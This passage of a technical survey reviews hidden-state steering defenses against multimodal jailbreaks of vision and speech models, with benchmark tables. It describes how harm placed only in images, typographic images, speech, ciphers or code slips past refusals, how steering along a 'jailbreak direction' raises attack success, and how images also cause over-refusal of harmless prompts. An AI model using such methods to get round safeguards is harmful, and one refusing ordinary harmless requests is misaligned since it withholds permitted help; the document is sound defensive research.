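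h′ = h (request + image) − αb

The paper gives two conflicting versions of this formula. The first adds the text-minus-image difference, which is the same as subtracting b. The final version subtracts that same difference, which it calls v, and this would push the state further from the text-only state. Suppose the harmfulness score is 4 for the request alone, 1 with a blank image and 2 with a photograph. The first version raises the photograph's score to 5, while the final version lowers it to −1. The paper's plots show the corrected states moving toward the text-only ones, so the first version must be the intended one.

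CMRM comes in two forms. The sample-level form measures b for each prompt by running the model on the request with no image and with a blank image. The dataset-level form collects the differences for many prompts in advance, takes their first principal component (the direction along which they vary most), and applies that same vector to every prompt. A principal component has no natural sign or length, so anyone reproducing this form has to choose both.

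| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No intervention | Dataset-level | Sample-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers on VLSafe | 61.53% | 5.41% | 3.15% |
| LLaVA-Bench-Coco (helpfulness, graded by GPT-4) | 79.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| ScienceQA (accuracy on school science questions) | 68.0% | 65.9% | 66.1% |

The losses in usefulness are small, under half a point for the 13-billion-parameter model. A vector taken from VLSafe alone also cut unsafe answers from 21.5% to 6.1% on a different set of jailbreak prompts.

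However, VLSafe is an easy test because the harm is already in the text. A method that made the model ignore the picture would do just as well. If the input image is blank, sample-level CMRM with α = 1 does this, since the formula then returns the text-only state. VLSafe therefore can't show whether CMRM helps when the picture contains the harm. If a user asks how to make "this product" and attaches a picture of a bomb, the bomb is missing from both runs that determine b. CMRM can remove the general effect of having an image, but the model must still work out from the picture that it should refuse.

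Some of the apparent safety may also come from confused replies. When asked how to use skis to hurt people, LLaVA-1.5-7B with sample-level CMRM refused properly at α = 0.7, but at α = 1 it replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." A judge that checks for unsafe content would probably count both replies as safe.

### ShiftDC and the harmfulness of a caption

Zou and colleagues studied the harder case, in which only the image reveals the harm. They took 160 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of questions such as "How to make a bomb?" reworded so that the dangerous object appears only in the image. The image is a generated picture, the dangerous keyword in writing, or both. They compared these requests with ordinary ones from LLaVA's training data. To make a text version of each input, they replaced the image with the model's description of it.

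Simple classifiers trained on the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B separated harmful from harmless inputs about 90% of the time on the text versions, compared with 65% on the image versions. When classifiers trained on text were tested on images, they labeled about 95% of the harmless inputs as harmless, but also about 70% of the harmful ones.

This is what one would expect if images push hidden states toward the harmless side. But it could also happen if the model failed to recognize what some of the pictures showed.

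Zou and colleagues then compared the modality shift with the direction from harmful to harmless text. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for requests that it refused. Blank images also moved the state toward the harmless side.

ShiftDC, as described earlier, removes only the part of the modality shift m that lies along this safety direction u. The corrected state ends up with exactly the caption's coordinate because u · u = 1:

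h′ · u = h (image) · u − (m · u)(u · u)

= h (image) · u − [h (image) · u − h (caption) · u]

= h (caption) · u

Suppose that u is (1, 0), the image state is (3, 5) and the caption state is (−2, 1). ShiftDC's direction points toward harmless text, so a high first coordinate here means that the input resembles a harmless one. (Reversing u would not change the result.) The correction is then:

m = (3, 5) − (−2, 1) = (5, 4)

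m · u = 5

h′ = (3, 5) − 5 × (1, 0) = (−2, 5)

The first number, the coordinate along u, now comes entirely from the caption, and the second comes from the image. If the caption had left out the weapon in the picture, its state might have been (4, 1), and the corrected state would then be (4, 5), even further on the harmless side than the original. To make useful captions more likely, ShiftDC includes the request in the prompt for a description.

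ShiftDC corrects many layers in a row, and each correction carries over into the next layer's running total. The coordinates match at every layer only if the code remeasures the shift after each correction. In the example, subtracting 5 at one layer and again at the next without remeasuring would move the coordinate to −7 instead of −2.

ShiftDC worked best when its correction started in the middle layers and worst when it started at the first layer, while CMRM worked best when it changed all 32 layers. This is probably because the image shifts the hidden state from the first layer, but a clear direction for harm forms only in the middle layers.

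### ShiftDC compared with ECSO and AdaShield

Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with two defenses that don't change hidden states. *ECSO* prompts the model to judge whether its reply is safe. If the model judges it unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and the model answers again. *AdaShield* adds a written instruction to check the image and text for harmful content. FigStep, the second safety benchmark, presents harmful instructions as images of text. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The MM-SafetyBench figures are averages over its 13 categories, except in the fourth row, which is calculated from the paper's results for eight of them.

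| Test | No defense | ECSO | AdaShield | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success (lower is better)* | | | | |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 45.4% | 40.3% | 42.6% | 38.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, written keywords | 69.3% | 43.0% | 42.6% | 39.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both together | 70.5% | 48.8% | 45.8% | 43.6% |
| Both together, eight clearly harmful categories | 53.3% | 18.8% | 13.1% | 10.3% |
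| FigStep | 62.4% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| *Usefulness (higher is better)* | | | | |
| MME perception (out of 2,000) | 1507.4 | 1487.2 | 1501.2 | 1507.4 |
| MME cognition (out of 800) | 355.7 | 350.9 | 352.8 | 356.2 |
| MM-Vet (out of 100) | 30.5 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 30.4 |

The 13-category averages understate how well all three defenses work, because five of the categories cover matters such as legal opinions and financial advice, where the model nearly always answers even without an image. In the other eight categories, which are clearly harmful, ShiftDC cut attack success from 53.3% to 10.3%. It also had the lowest average attack success across all 13 categories on each of the five models tested, although usually by only a few points.

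Generated pictures on their own did not make LLaVA-1.5-7B less safe. Attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with the pictures and 49.2% with plain text questions, so most of the extra risk came from writing inside images. The text-only figure may be wrong, though, because the paper lists the same text-only results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B in all 13 categories, which is almost certainly a copying error.

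The scoring is crude. A reply counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "However", "responsible" and "important to note". Full instructions for a crime would therefore count as safe if they ended with a reminder to be responsible. A harmless reply without any of these phrases counts as a successful attack.

The setup of the usefulness comparison also favors ShiftDC. Zou and colleagues ran ECSO without its safety check, so it replaced every image with a caption, including harmless ones. The full method would keep the image for most ordinary questions. They used AdaShield with a fixed instruction, although it has a version that adapts the instruction to the attack. They tested for over-refusal by asking each model whether clearly harmless requests were harmful. ShiftDC raised the rate of false alarms by at most 1.6 percentage points, but these tests included no harmless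 requests that sound dangerous.

Zou and colleagues describe the added computation as two extra forward passes, but the first step takes many passes because it generates a whole caption token by token. The second is a single pass that records hidden states. The average time per reply on MM-SafetyBench rose from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, compared with 0.65 for ECSO.

### Whether the shift causes the failures

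An image clearly can cause a failure, since LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses nearly all VLSafe requests without the image. It is less clear which part of the displacement is responsible. Zou and colleagues argue that the image makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, but their cosine similarities only show that such a shift accompanies the failures. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which directions found by classifiers had no effect on a model's behavior, so a study has to change the hidden state to establish a cause.

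*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for requests whose text is harmful. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models, harmful requests that the model answered had different hidden states from both harmless requests and refused ones. Many of the harmful answers included warnings. In one, LLaVA explained how to hack into a device and then noted that hacking is illegal. The researchers conclude that these models represent the harm but fail to refuse. Aziz and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about rare languages.

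Wei and colleagues define a *jailbreak direction* d as the average hidden state of answered harmful requests minus that of refused ones, scaled to length 1. Their method, JRS-Rem, measures how the image moves the state compared with the request alone:

Δ = h (request + image) − h (request)

It then removes the part of this shift that lies along d:

h′ = h (request + image) − (Δ · d)d

The corrected state has the same coordinate along d as the text-only request, by the same algebra as for ShiftDC. The method applies the correction only if Δ · d is more than 0.2 times the length of Δ, which leaves most harmless prompts unchanged.

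On LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing more of this component steadily lowered attack success. Pushing refused requests along the direction d produced harmful answers to between 67.7% and 80.1% of them. The direction therefore affects refusal, which is not very surprising, since the researchers defined it by the difference between answers and refusals.

Their comparison of defenses is more informative because the methods remove different parts of the shift. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with images that combined a generated picture with written keywords. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three checks (a keyword list and two safety classifiers) flagged the reply as harmful. The first three columns give attack success on three sets of explicitly harmful requests. The others give usefulness scores, with MME out of 2,800.

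| Defense | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 49.8% | 32.1 | 64.0% | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.3% | 22.2% | 27.3 | 39.5% | 1292.3 |
| ECSO | 31.6% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.1 | 57.8% | 1505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 42.5% | 30.0 | 64.1% | 1573.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 15.3 | 45.2% | 679.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 31.6 | 64.0% | 1754.9 |

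With ShiftDC, 72.9% of the HADES attacks still succeeded. Removing the shift along the jailbreak direction instead lowered the success rate to 12.4%. ShiftDC should have restored most of the refusals if images worked mainly by making requests look harmless. So for written requests, images seem to disrupt mainly the link between the model's representation of harm and its refusal.

This doesn't refute Zou and colleagues, because the harm in their data was only in the image. A model that doesn't recognize a bomb in a picture can't respond to the danger. JRS-Rem was weaker on LLaVA when only the image revealed the harm, and 35.3% of such attacks still succeeded on HADES. It did much better on ShareGPT4V, where 9.2% succeeded.

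The table warrants caution because Wei and colleagues designed the winning method and had to set up the competing methods themselves. They also took the jailbreak direction from HADES, though JRS-Rem did well on the other two sets too. ShiftDC's direction came from MM-SafetyBench, the set on which ShiftDC did best. ShiftDC also did much better on ShareGPT4V than on LLaVA, and on ShareGPT4V it cut attack success on HADES from 71.7% to 26.5%.

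The results for CMRM are especially hard to reconcile. On ScienceQA, sample-level CMRM lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by about 2 points in the original study and 19 points in this one. The two implementations may well differ, and the contradictory signs in the CMRM paper make the method easy to reproduce wrongly.

### What images do to newer models

Newer models are much harder to attack in this way. Without a defense, attacks from HADES succeeded 84.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 14.9% of the time on Qwen2-VL-7B. JRS-Rem lowered the rate on Qwen2-VL-7B to 2.8%.

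*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with 472 harmful intents. The first tests stated the harm in writing and varied the image. The next tests used a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, so only the image revealed the harm. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, blank image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words as an image |
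|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

On all ten models, a blank image changed the refusal rate by at most 10 points, and the largest change was an increase. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a blank image had raised unsafe answers to VLSafe by 55 points. However, the researchers chose intents that models reliably refuse in text, so the test provides little evidence about borderline requests.

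The remaining weakness is with harm that appears only in a picture. All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful words than when it contained a harmful picture. Their refusals seem to depend heavily on text, even text inside an image.

Li and colleagues found further evidence of this by disabling individual neurons, setting each to its average value on harmless requests. In each model, they identified 48 to 130 neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text. Disabling these lowered refusals of harmful text by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral request by 20 points. When they ran the same search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new images.

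A method that moves image inputs closer to text therefore targets the mechanism these models use to refuse. The researchers also report that text safety can be described with about five directions per layer, while visual safety needs at least 50. The evidence for the figure of five is weak, because removing five text directions at one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusals by only 5 points.

In some models, an image now makes refusal more likely. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to 100 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it hardly changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On three of the four models, the image had almost no effect on plainly harmless instructions. Claude had answered 18 of 100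 harmful prompts without the image, and it stopped answering those 18 when the image was added.

Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran themselves, also showed a rise of about 30 points, so the effect is not limited to commercial services with hidden filters. The extra length does not cause it. The largest blank image adds about 2,300 tokens to a prompt for this model, and the refusal rate with that image was 86%. The rate was 54% both with the same amount of filler text and with nothing added.

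But the same kind of blank image made other models less safe, raising attack success from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Hidden states also suggest that the direction of the shift depends on the model and isn't an inherent effect of images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that the shift in Gemma 3 lies along the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues found a shift toward harmless text in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

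CMRM and ShiftDC measure the shift and undo it, whichever way it points. On a model that becomes too cautious with images, they should in principle reduce over-refusal, but they might also remove some protection against harmful requests. JRS-Rem acts only when an image moves the model's internal state toward answering, so it would leave the extra refusals caused by images in place.

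## Carrying a text refusal direction into images and speech

CMRM and ShiftDC need a second run for each prompt, or examples with images, to measure how an image changes the hidden state. It takes less work to compute a refusal direction from written prompts and apply it directly to other kinds of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini) applies this approach to images and video, and *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a refusal signal from written text on speech. Both methods work on most of the models tested, but only after a correction. The need to improve refusals is clearer for images than for speech, because several recent models refuse spoken requests about as often as written ones.

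### Why harmless images score high for refusal

D'Incà and colleagues computed a difference of means at the last token of each prompt, using harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then asked models to caption harmful and harmless pictures from ViSU, a set of 5,000 image pairs, and steered each model at one layer:

h′ = h + α(h · u)u

Unlike a fixed addition, this multiplies whatever score the prompt already has:

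h′ · u = (1 + α)(h · u)

Positive scores become more positive and negative scores more negative, which should make the model refuse harmful images more often and harmless ones less often.

At most layers, the models refused more of the harmful images, so the text direction carries some information about images. But they also refused many harmless ones. At layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the harmless images.

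The researchers found that harmful and harmless images both had high scores along the refusal direction, especially in Gemma 3. Suppose any image adds 5 to the score, while harmful content adds 1 and harmless content subtracts 1. The scores are then 6 and 4. With α = 1, the method raises them to 12 and 8, which pushes both images toward refusal.

Larger values of α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more harmful and harmless images. Gemma 3 refused fewer harmless images than those two, but its safety was already getting worse at α = 2, probably because α multiplies a score that the image has already inflated. At α = 2 the score triples, which may move the hidden state outside the range that later layers can process.

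### Centering and the rule it produces

To estimate what every image contributes, D'Incà and colleagues ran the models on randomly colored images with no recognizable content. They averaged the hidden states to get a neutral state n and measured each new prompt relative to it:

s = (h − n) · u

In the example, n · u is 5, so the harmful image now scores 1 and the harmless one −1. This *centering* worked almost as well with eight colored images as with 128.

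Centering subtracts the same number from every score along the direction, and its practical benefit is to make zero a sensible cutoff. It doesn't make harmful and harmless images any easier to tell apart along that direction. The researchers do report better separation, but they measure it with cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the hidden state, and centering changes that length.

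Their full method, *MARS* (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), changes a prompt's hidden state only if s is positive. The size of the change depends on r, the distance from the centered state to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text prompts and one for answered ones. MARS computes its strength as α = r/s and then adds αsu. The score cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

if s > 0, h′ = h + ru

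if s ≤ 0, h′ = h

The researchers describe the strength as adaptive, but it adapts to r, not to how harmful the prompt looks. MARS is in effect a gate like the one Aziz and colleagues built for rare languages, but its cutoff comes from colored images instead of labeled examples. CMRM subtracts the effect of a blank image from the state itself, whereas MARS uses the neutral state only for measurement and leaves the image's contribution in place.

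MARS also chooses which layer to steer without using any harmful images. It favors layers where a second set of written prompts gives a similar refusal direction, where harmful and harmless text separate well, and where harmless text lies far from the refusal side. The chosen layers ranged from 22 to 26. Steering every layer instead left Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refusing fewer than 1% of harmful images, and lowered InternVL's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, from 36.5% to 18.0%. *Compositional Unalignment* cites a finding that the refusal vector shrinks sharply in the middle layers when text and image conflict, which may be one reason the choice of layer matters so much.

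### Results on images and video

The table shows refusal rates on ViSU and accuracy on MMMU, an easier version of the exam. Without intervention, the models refused at most 0.5% of the harmless images.

| Model | Harmful refused, no intervention | Harmful / harmless refused, MARS without centering | Harmful / harmless refused, full MARS | MMMU before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 26.4% / 4.0% | 43.3% / 1.3% | 39.8% / 39.8% |
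| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 97.1% / 99.2% | 68.1% / 7.3% | 50.1% / 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 72.8% / 63.9% | 70.4% / 10.3% | 51.3% / 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 97.9% / 14.8% | 78.5% / 2.2% | 50.8% / 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 66.4% / 5.3% | 51.1% / 0.6% | 50.8% / 38.2% |

Molmo2 and InternVL need centering because they refuse most harmless images without it. On the two Qwen models, centering nearly eliminates over-refusal but also lets through more harmful images, and it lowers selectivity overall (from 83 to 76 points on Qwen3-VL, and from 61 to 51 on Qwen3.5). The cutoff set from the neutral images is evidently too high for these models.

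Qwen3.5 also lost 12.6 points on MMMU, a quarter of its correct answers, though the researchers call its over-refusal modest. The model refused almost none of the harmless ViSU images, so a test on ordinary pictures can miss serious damage to other tasks.

ViSU is a somewhat odd test of safety, since describing a violent photograph doesn't necessarily help anyone do harm. The HADES results are more relevant. When D'Incà and colleagues paired HADES images with the original harmful requests, the five models refused 77% to 97% of them. When the researchers instead used a neutral request to explain the activity shown, the models refused 17% to 65% of the time. MARS raised refusal rates on the neutral request from 17.9% to 59.2% on Gemma 3, from 16.7% to 88.3% on InternVL and from 62.0% to 98.3% on Qwen3-VL.

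These rates count any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal. On InternVL, 88.3% of the replies counted as refusals, but a safety classifier labeled 20.2% of the replies unsafe. At least 8% of the replies must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been labeled unsafe.

The same text direction raised refusal rates on video. On a benchmark that pairs harmful videos with innocent-sounding requests, they rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL. D'Incà and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless videos, so some of these gains may be over-refusal.

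MARS even helped LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful written instructions used to compute its direction. Refusals rose by 28 points on ViSU and 32 points on HADES. A model thus needs some safety training in text to supply a usable direction, but that training doesn't have to be strong.

Research on emotions provides independent evidence that text directions can affect how a model processes pictures. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) added emotion vectors computed from text to Qwen3-VL's hidden states at the image tokens. This raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of faces, multiplying the probability by more than 400, and by 4.77 on another. Vectors computed from photographs of faces had about the same effect. The text vectors worked even though their cosine similarity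 with the photograph vectors was only about 0.25, as also happened with Bashkir and English.

Steering may also make a model attend less to the picture. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that changing the hidden states of later text tokens can drown out visual information. It therefore trains the steering vector to cause a change similar to the one a relevant image would cause. MARS has no such safeguard, though its stable MMMU scores on four of the five models suggest the problem is limited there.

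### Why vectors from speech failed

Speech reaches a language model much as an image does, through an encoder and a projector. Lin and colleagues first tried to compute steering vectors entirely from spoken requests.

The researchers built a spoken version of FigStep by converting 350 harmful questions to speech. A language model rewrote each question into a harmless one with similar wording. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became a question about obtaining an official one. The researchers used 100 pairs to compute vectors and the other 250 for testing. Every recording came with a written instruction asking for detailed steps.

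The first vector was the average internal state for harmless speech minus the average for harmful speech. The second was the average for refused harmful requests minus the average for answered ones. Adding the first raised attack success from 51.6% to 84.0% on Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 72.4% on Kimi-Audio. Adding the second raised it to 90.8% and 30.7%, respectively.

The researchers attribute the failure to how the model represents speech. Harmful and harmless text overlap in the early layers and separate later, whereas harmful and harmless speech were separate at every layer they examined. They conclude that speech has no shared region through which a vector could move a harmful request. But separation alone is a poor explanation, because a difference of means normally works better when the groups are further apart. A more plausible problem is that groups that differ from the first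 layers may differ in sound or wording as well as in harm.

The first vector also appears to have the wrong sign. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal by adding the harmful average minus the harmless one. Lin and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so their vector should make harmful requests look harmless and get more answers. If the speech direction does control refusal, attack success would be expected to rise, and subtracting the vector instead might have worked. The second vector has the right sign, so its failure is better evidence that directions computed from speech can be unreliable.

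### Taking the signal from a written refusal

SARSteer avoids comparing different recordings. It runs the model twice on each harmful recording, and in the second run adds the sentence "I cannot assist with that." to the written instruction. At each layer, the raw vector is

v = average h (speech + instruction + refusal sentence) − average h (speech + instruction)

The same recordings appear in both averages, so subtracting one average from the other cancels most of what depends on the voice or the question and leaves mainly the effect of the refusal sentence.

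Adding v to every prompt would also affect harmless requests. To limit this, SARSteer applies principal component analysis to the hidden states of 100 harmless recordings and finds the ten directions along which they vary most. If these directions are the columns of U, the method removes the part of v that lies along them and adds a tenth of the rest:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

h′ = h + 0.1v⊥

For example, if v is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary only along the first number, v⊥ is (0, 4).

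This step makes the same addition to harmful and harmless prompts, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Lin and colleagues argue that how readily a model refuses harmless requests depends mostly on the directions in U, so a change at right angles to them has little effect. They support this with a local approximation rather than a direct measurement. Their main empirical evidence is that without this step, attack success was similar but over-refusal was higher.

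### Results on speech

Lin and colleagues used a language model to judge attack success. They measured refusals separately with a list of phrases, and the selectivity figures here are calculated from those results. All figures are for the spoken FigStep test.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Selectivity before (points) | Selectivity after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 10.8% | 40 | 60 |
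| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 10.0% | 23 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0% | 31.2% | 44 | 60 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2% | 5.2% | 91 | 88 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0% | 30.0% | 43 | 38 |

On Qwen2-Audio, the same vector, computed only from FigStep, also cut attack success on spoken versions of two other benchmarks, from 27.5% to 13.4% on SORRY-Bench and from 48.8% to 18.0% on AJailBench. General audio ability hardly changed. A written safety instruction called FSD cut attack success on FigStep almost as much as the vector did, to 12.0%, but it made the model refuse 63.6% of the harmless requests.

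The gains are much smaller on the last three models, and selectivity falls slightly on two of them. Kimi-Audio's attack success was already low, so most of its large gain in selectivity probably came from answering more harmless requests, an unexpected effect of adding a refusal vector. The phrase list may have contributed, because it includes "avoid" and "Hello!" and so can count ordinary answers as refusals.

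The choice of refusal sentence matters too. When Lin and colleagues computed Kimi's vector from a long safety instruction instead, attack success fell to 1.2%, but selectivity was only 38 points.

The attack success rates are probably somewhat overstated. Human annotators checked 500 of the judge's labels across five models and disagreed with 46. In 43 of those cases, the judge had labeled a safe reply unsafe, usually because the model refused and then explained the danger.

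### Whether speech weakens refusals

A repair for speech is useful only if models are less safe with spoken requests than with written ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VoxSafeBench* by giving eight model variants the same requests as text and as speech, in English and Chinese. This group is separate from those behind PolyRefuse and INCLINE. The table shows results for five of the models, with refusal rates for English and leakage rates for both languages combined.

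| Model | Harmful requests refused, text / speech | Single-turn jailbreaks refused, text / speech | Credentials leaked, text / speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% / 98.5% | 78.0% / 63.3% | 66.8% / 62.9% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% / 94.3% | 22.5% / 45.6% | 81.2% / 74.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% / 98.2% | 43.6% / 44.2% | 72.6% / 69.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% / 92.2% | 17.4% / 47.7% | 68.5% / 89.8% |
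| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% / 92.1% | 24.3% / 29.4% | 23.9% / 77.7% |

Speaking a plain harmful request instead of writing it lowers these models' safety by at most a point, and it raises Gemini-3-Pro's by about ten. Jailbreaks also often work less well in speech, which the researchers suggest is because models give longer and more detailed answers to text. Kimi-Audio is the exception, as its safety drops by about 15 points when jailbreaks are spoken.

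When asked to repeat, format or save credentials such as passwords and account numbers, Gemini-3-Pro leaked them more than three times as often in speech as in text. This gap is in principle a good case for borrowing states from text, but only Google can change Gemini's hidden states. The open models show no such gap because they leak most credentials even in text, so borrowing their text states would add little protection.

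The Gemini models were also less fair in speech than in text. When asked to choose between two candidates who differed only in a stated trait such as gender or race, they gave a neutral answer less often in most cases, with drops of 4 to 25 points.

The largest gaps appeared when the words were harmless and only the sound signaled a risk. For example, a child might ask how to use a power drill. Qwen3-Omni identified children's voices 90% of the time when asked directly, but it took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Gemini-3-Pro did so in 39.5% of its answers, and in 85.0% when a written note said the speaker was a child. A method could perhaps borrow the hidden state that the note produces. A general refusal vector would be a crude substitute, because the model should usually suggest getting an adult's help rather than refuse.

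Borrowing from text would help less with anger. Gemini-3-Pro responded to the anger in 16.3% of cases when an angry speaker asked about using a freshly sharpened knife, and in only 32.0% when the anger was stated in writing. Most of the failure therefore also occurs in text.

Older models may have a larger gap for ordinary harmful requests. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared text and speech on 1,400 harmful prompts and reported a relative loss of safety in speech of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. They give no formula for this measure, and the absolute loss may be small because attacks in speech succeeded only about 11% and 10% of the time, respectively. Their automated judge also matched a human annotator on only 68% of safety labels.

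Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that Qwen2-Audio has a problem with speech. They found an attack success rate of 51.6% for spoken FigStep questions on that model and 10.0% for the written questions on Qwen2, a text model. Speech may not account for the whole gap, because the models differ. Still, SARSteer had its greatest success on a model that probably did have a problem with speech, and there was little for it to repair in Qwen3-Omni.

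### What each method has to correct

MARS and SARSteer need different corrections because only MARS measures the prompt's score. MARS therefore has to center the state before measuring the score. Its direction needs no correction because it comes from text-only prompts.

Whatever the recordings have in common cancels automatically in SARSteer's vector. SARSteer then adds the vector without checking the score, so centering would not change what it does. Without that check, the vector must have little effect on harmless requests, so SARSteer removes from it the directions along which those requests vary.

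MARS and SARSteer also rely on text to different degrees. MARS computes its direction entirely from written prompts and otherwise needs only a few colored images. SARSteer uses the meaning of a written sentence, but it computes both of its averages from prompts with speech and needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless recordings. MARS is therefore the stronger evidence that a direction computed from one kind of input works on another.

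If harmful and harmless speech separate at every layer, as Lin and colleagues report, a gate on speech states should be easy to build. It could apply SARSteer's vector only to requests that look harmful, as MARS does with its own vector.

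## Encoded text and unfamiliar task domains

A gate can act on a harmful request only if the model's hidden states already show the harm when the gate reads them. Hidden states may not show it when the request is encoded, because the model may have to decode the text first. No published study appears to have used a vector from plain text to restore refusals of encoded requests, so most of the evidence is about detecting harm. For tool use, one study has directly tested a refusal signal from chat, and the signal mostly stopped models from calling tools at all.

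### Why encoded text differs from a foreign language

Surface encodings keep the words of a request but replace letters with look-alikes or insert invisible characters. Ciphers replace or rearrange the letters themselves. Other methods hide the request inside program code.

Even a rare language usually appears in pre-training as meaningful text, so a model can learn what its words mean, but a word in cipher usually breaks into fragments that the model hasn't learned to connect with anything. The model may still decode the message piece by piece, perhaps only while writing its answer.

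If so, a change at the last prompt token would come too early. Harmful and harmless encoded prompts would have similar harmfulness scores at that token, as in the overlapping case of the worked example. A fixed vector would push both toward refusal, while the gate built by Aziz and colleagues might class both as harmless and ablate the harm direction. Only parts of this hypothesis have been tested.

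### When harm becomes readable

When a harmful prompt is in plain text, its harmfulness can be detected in the model's internal states before the answer begins, but not in the first layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked a harm score at the last prompt token through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, the score stayed near zero in roughly the first eight layers and then rose steadily. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traced the causes of harmful answers mainly to the last prompt tokens, in late layers. If a model needs some of its layers to decode a prompt, fewer remain for representing that the prompt is harmful.

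The best evidence that decoding matters comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations for plain-text conversations, then applied it unchanged to five letter-level ciphers. Its AUC was about 0.60, close to chance. After they trained the model itself to read the ciphers, the same classifier reached about 0.99, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

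The plain-text harm signal therefore appears only if the model can decode the cipher. The experiment doesn't show when the signal appears, because the classifier combines evidence from the whole conversation, including the answer. To find out, researchers could compare readings at the last prompt token with readings during the answer. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be harmful from the hidden states after its first token, and *AERIC* (2026) monitors every token as the model writes. If the signal appears only during the answer, a repair would have to act there too, as Kompella and Mahajan did when they added a harm direction at every step.

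### OMNIGuard

The broadest test of harm detection is Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, which the EMNLP conference published as *MULTIGUARD*. They first looked for the layer where an English sentence and its translation have the most similar hidden states compared with unrelated sentences:

U = average cos(sentence, its translation) − average cos(sentence, unrelated translation)

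In Llama-3.3-70B, U peaked at layer 57 for natural languages and was much lower for ciphers. The model's representations of encoded sentences are therefore much less similar to those of the English originals.

The researchers averaged the hidden states at layer 57 over all tokens of a prompt and trained a small neural network to classify the result. The training set had 2,800 English examples, translated into about half of 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers or other encodings. They built separate classifiers for images and speech on models that accept those inputs.

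| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 53 natural languages | 86.2% |
| 20 ciphers and other encodings | 73.1% |
| Images | 88.3% |
| Speech | 93.1% |
| Requests hidden in code, no examples | about 50% |
| Requests hidden in code, fewer than five examples | close to 100% |

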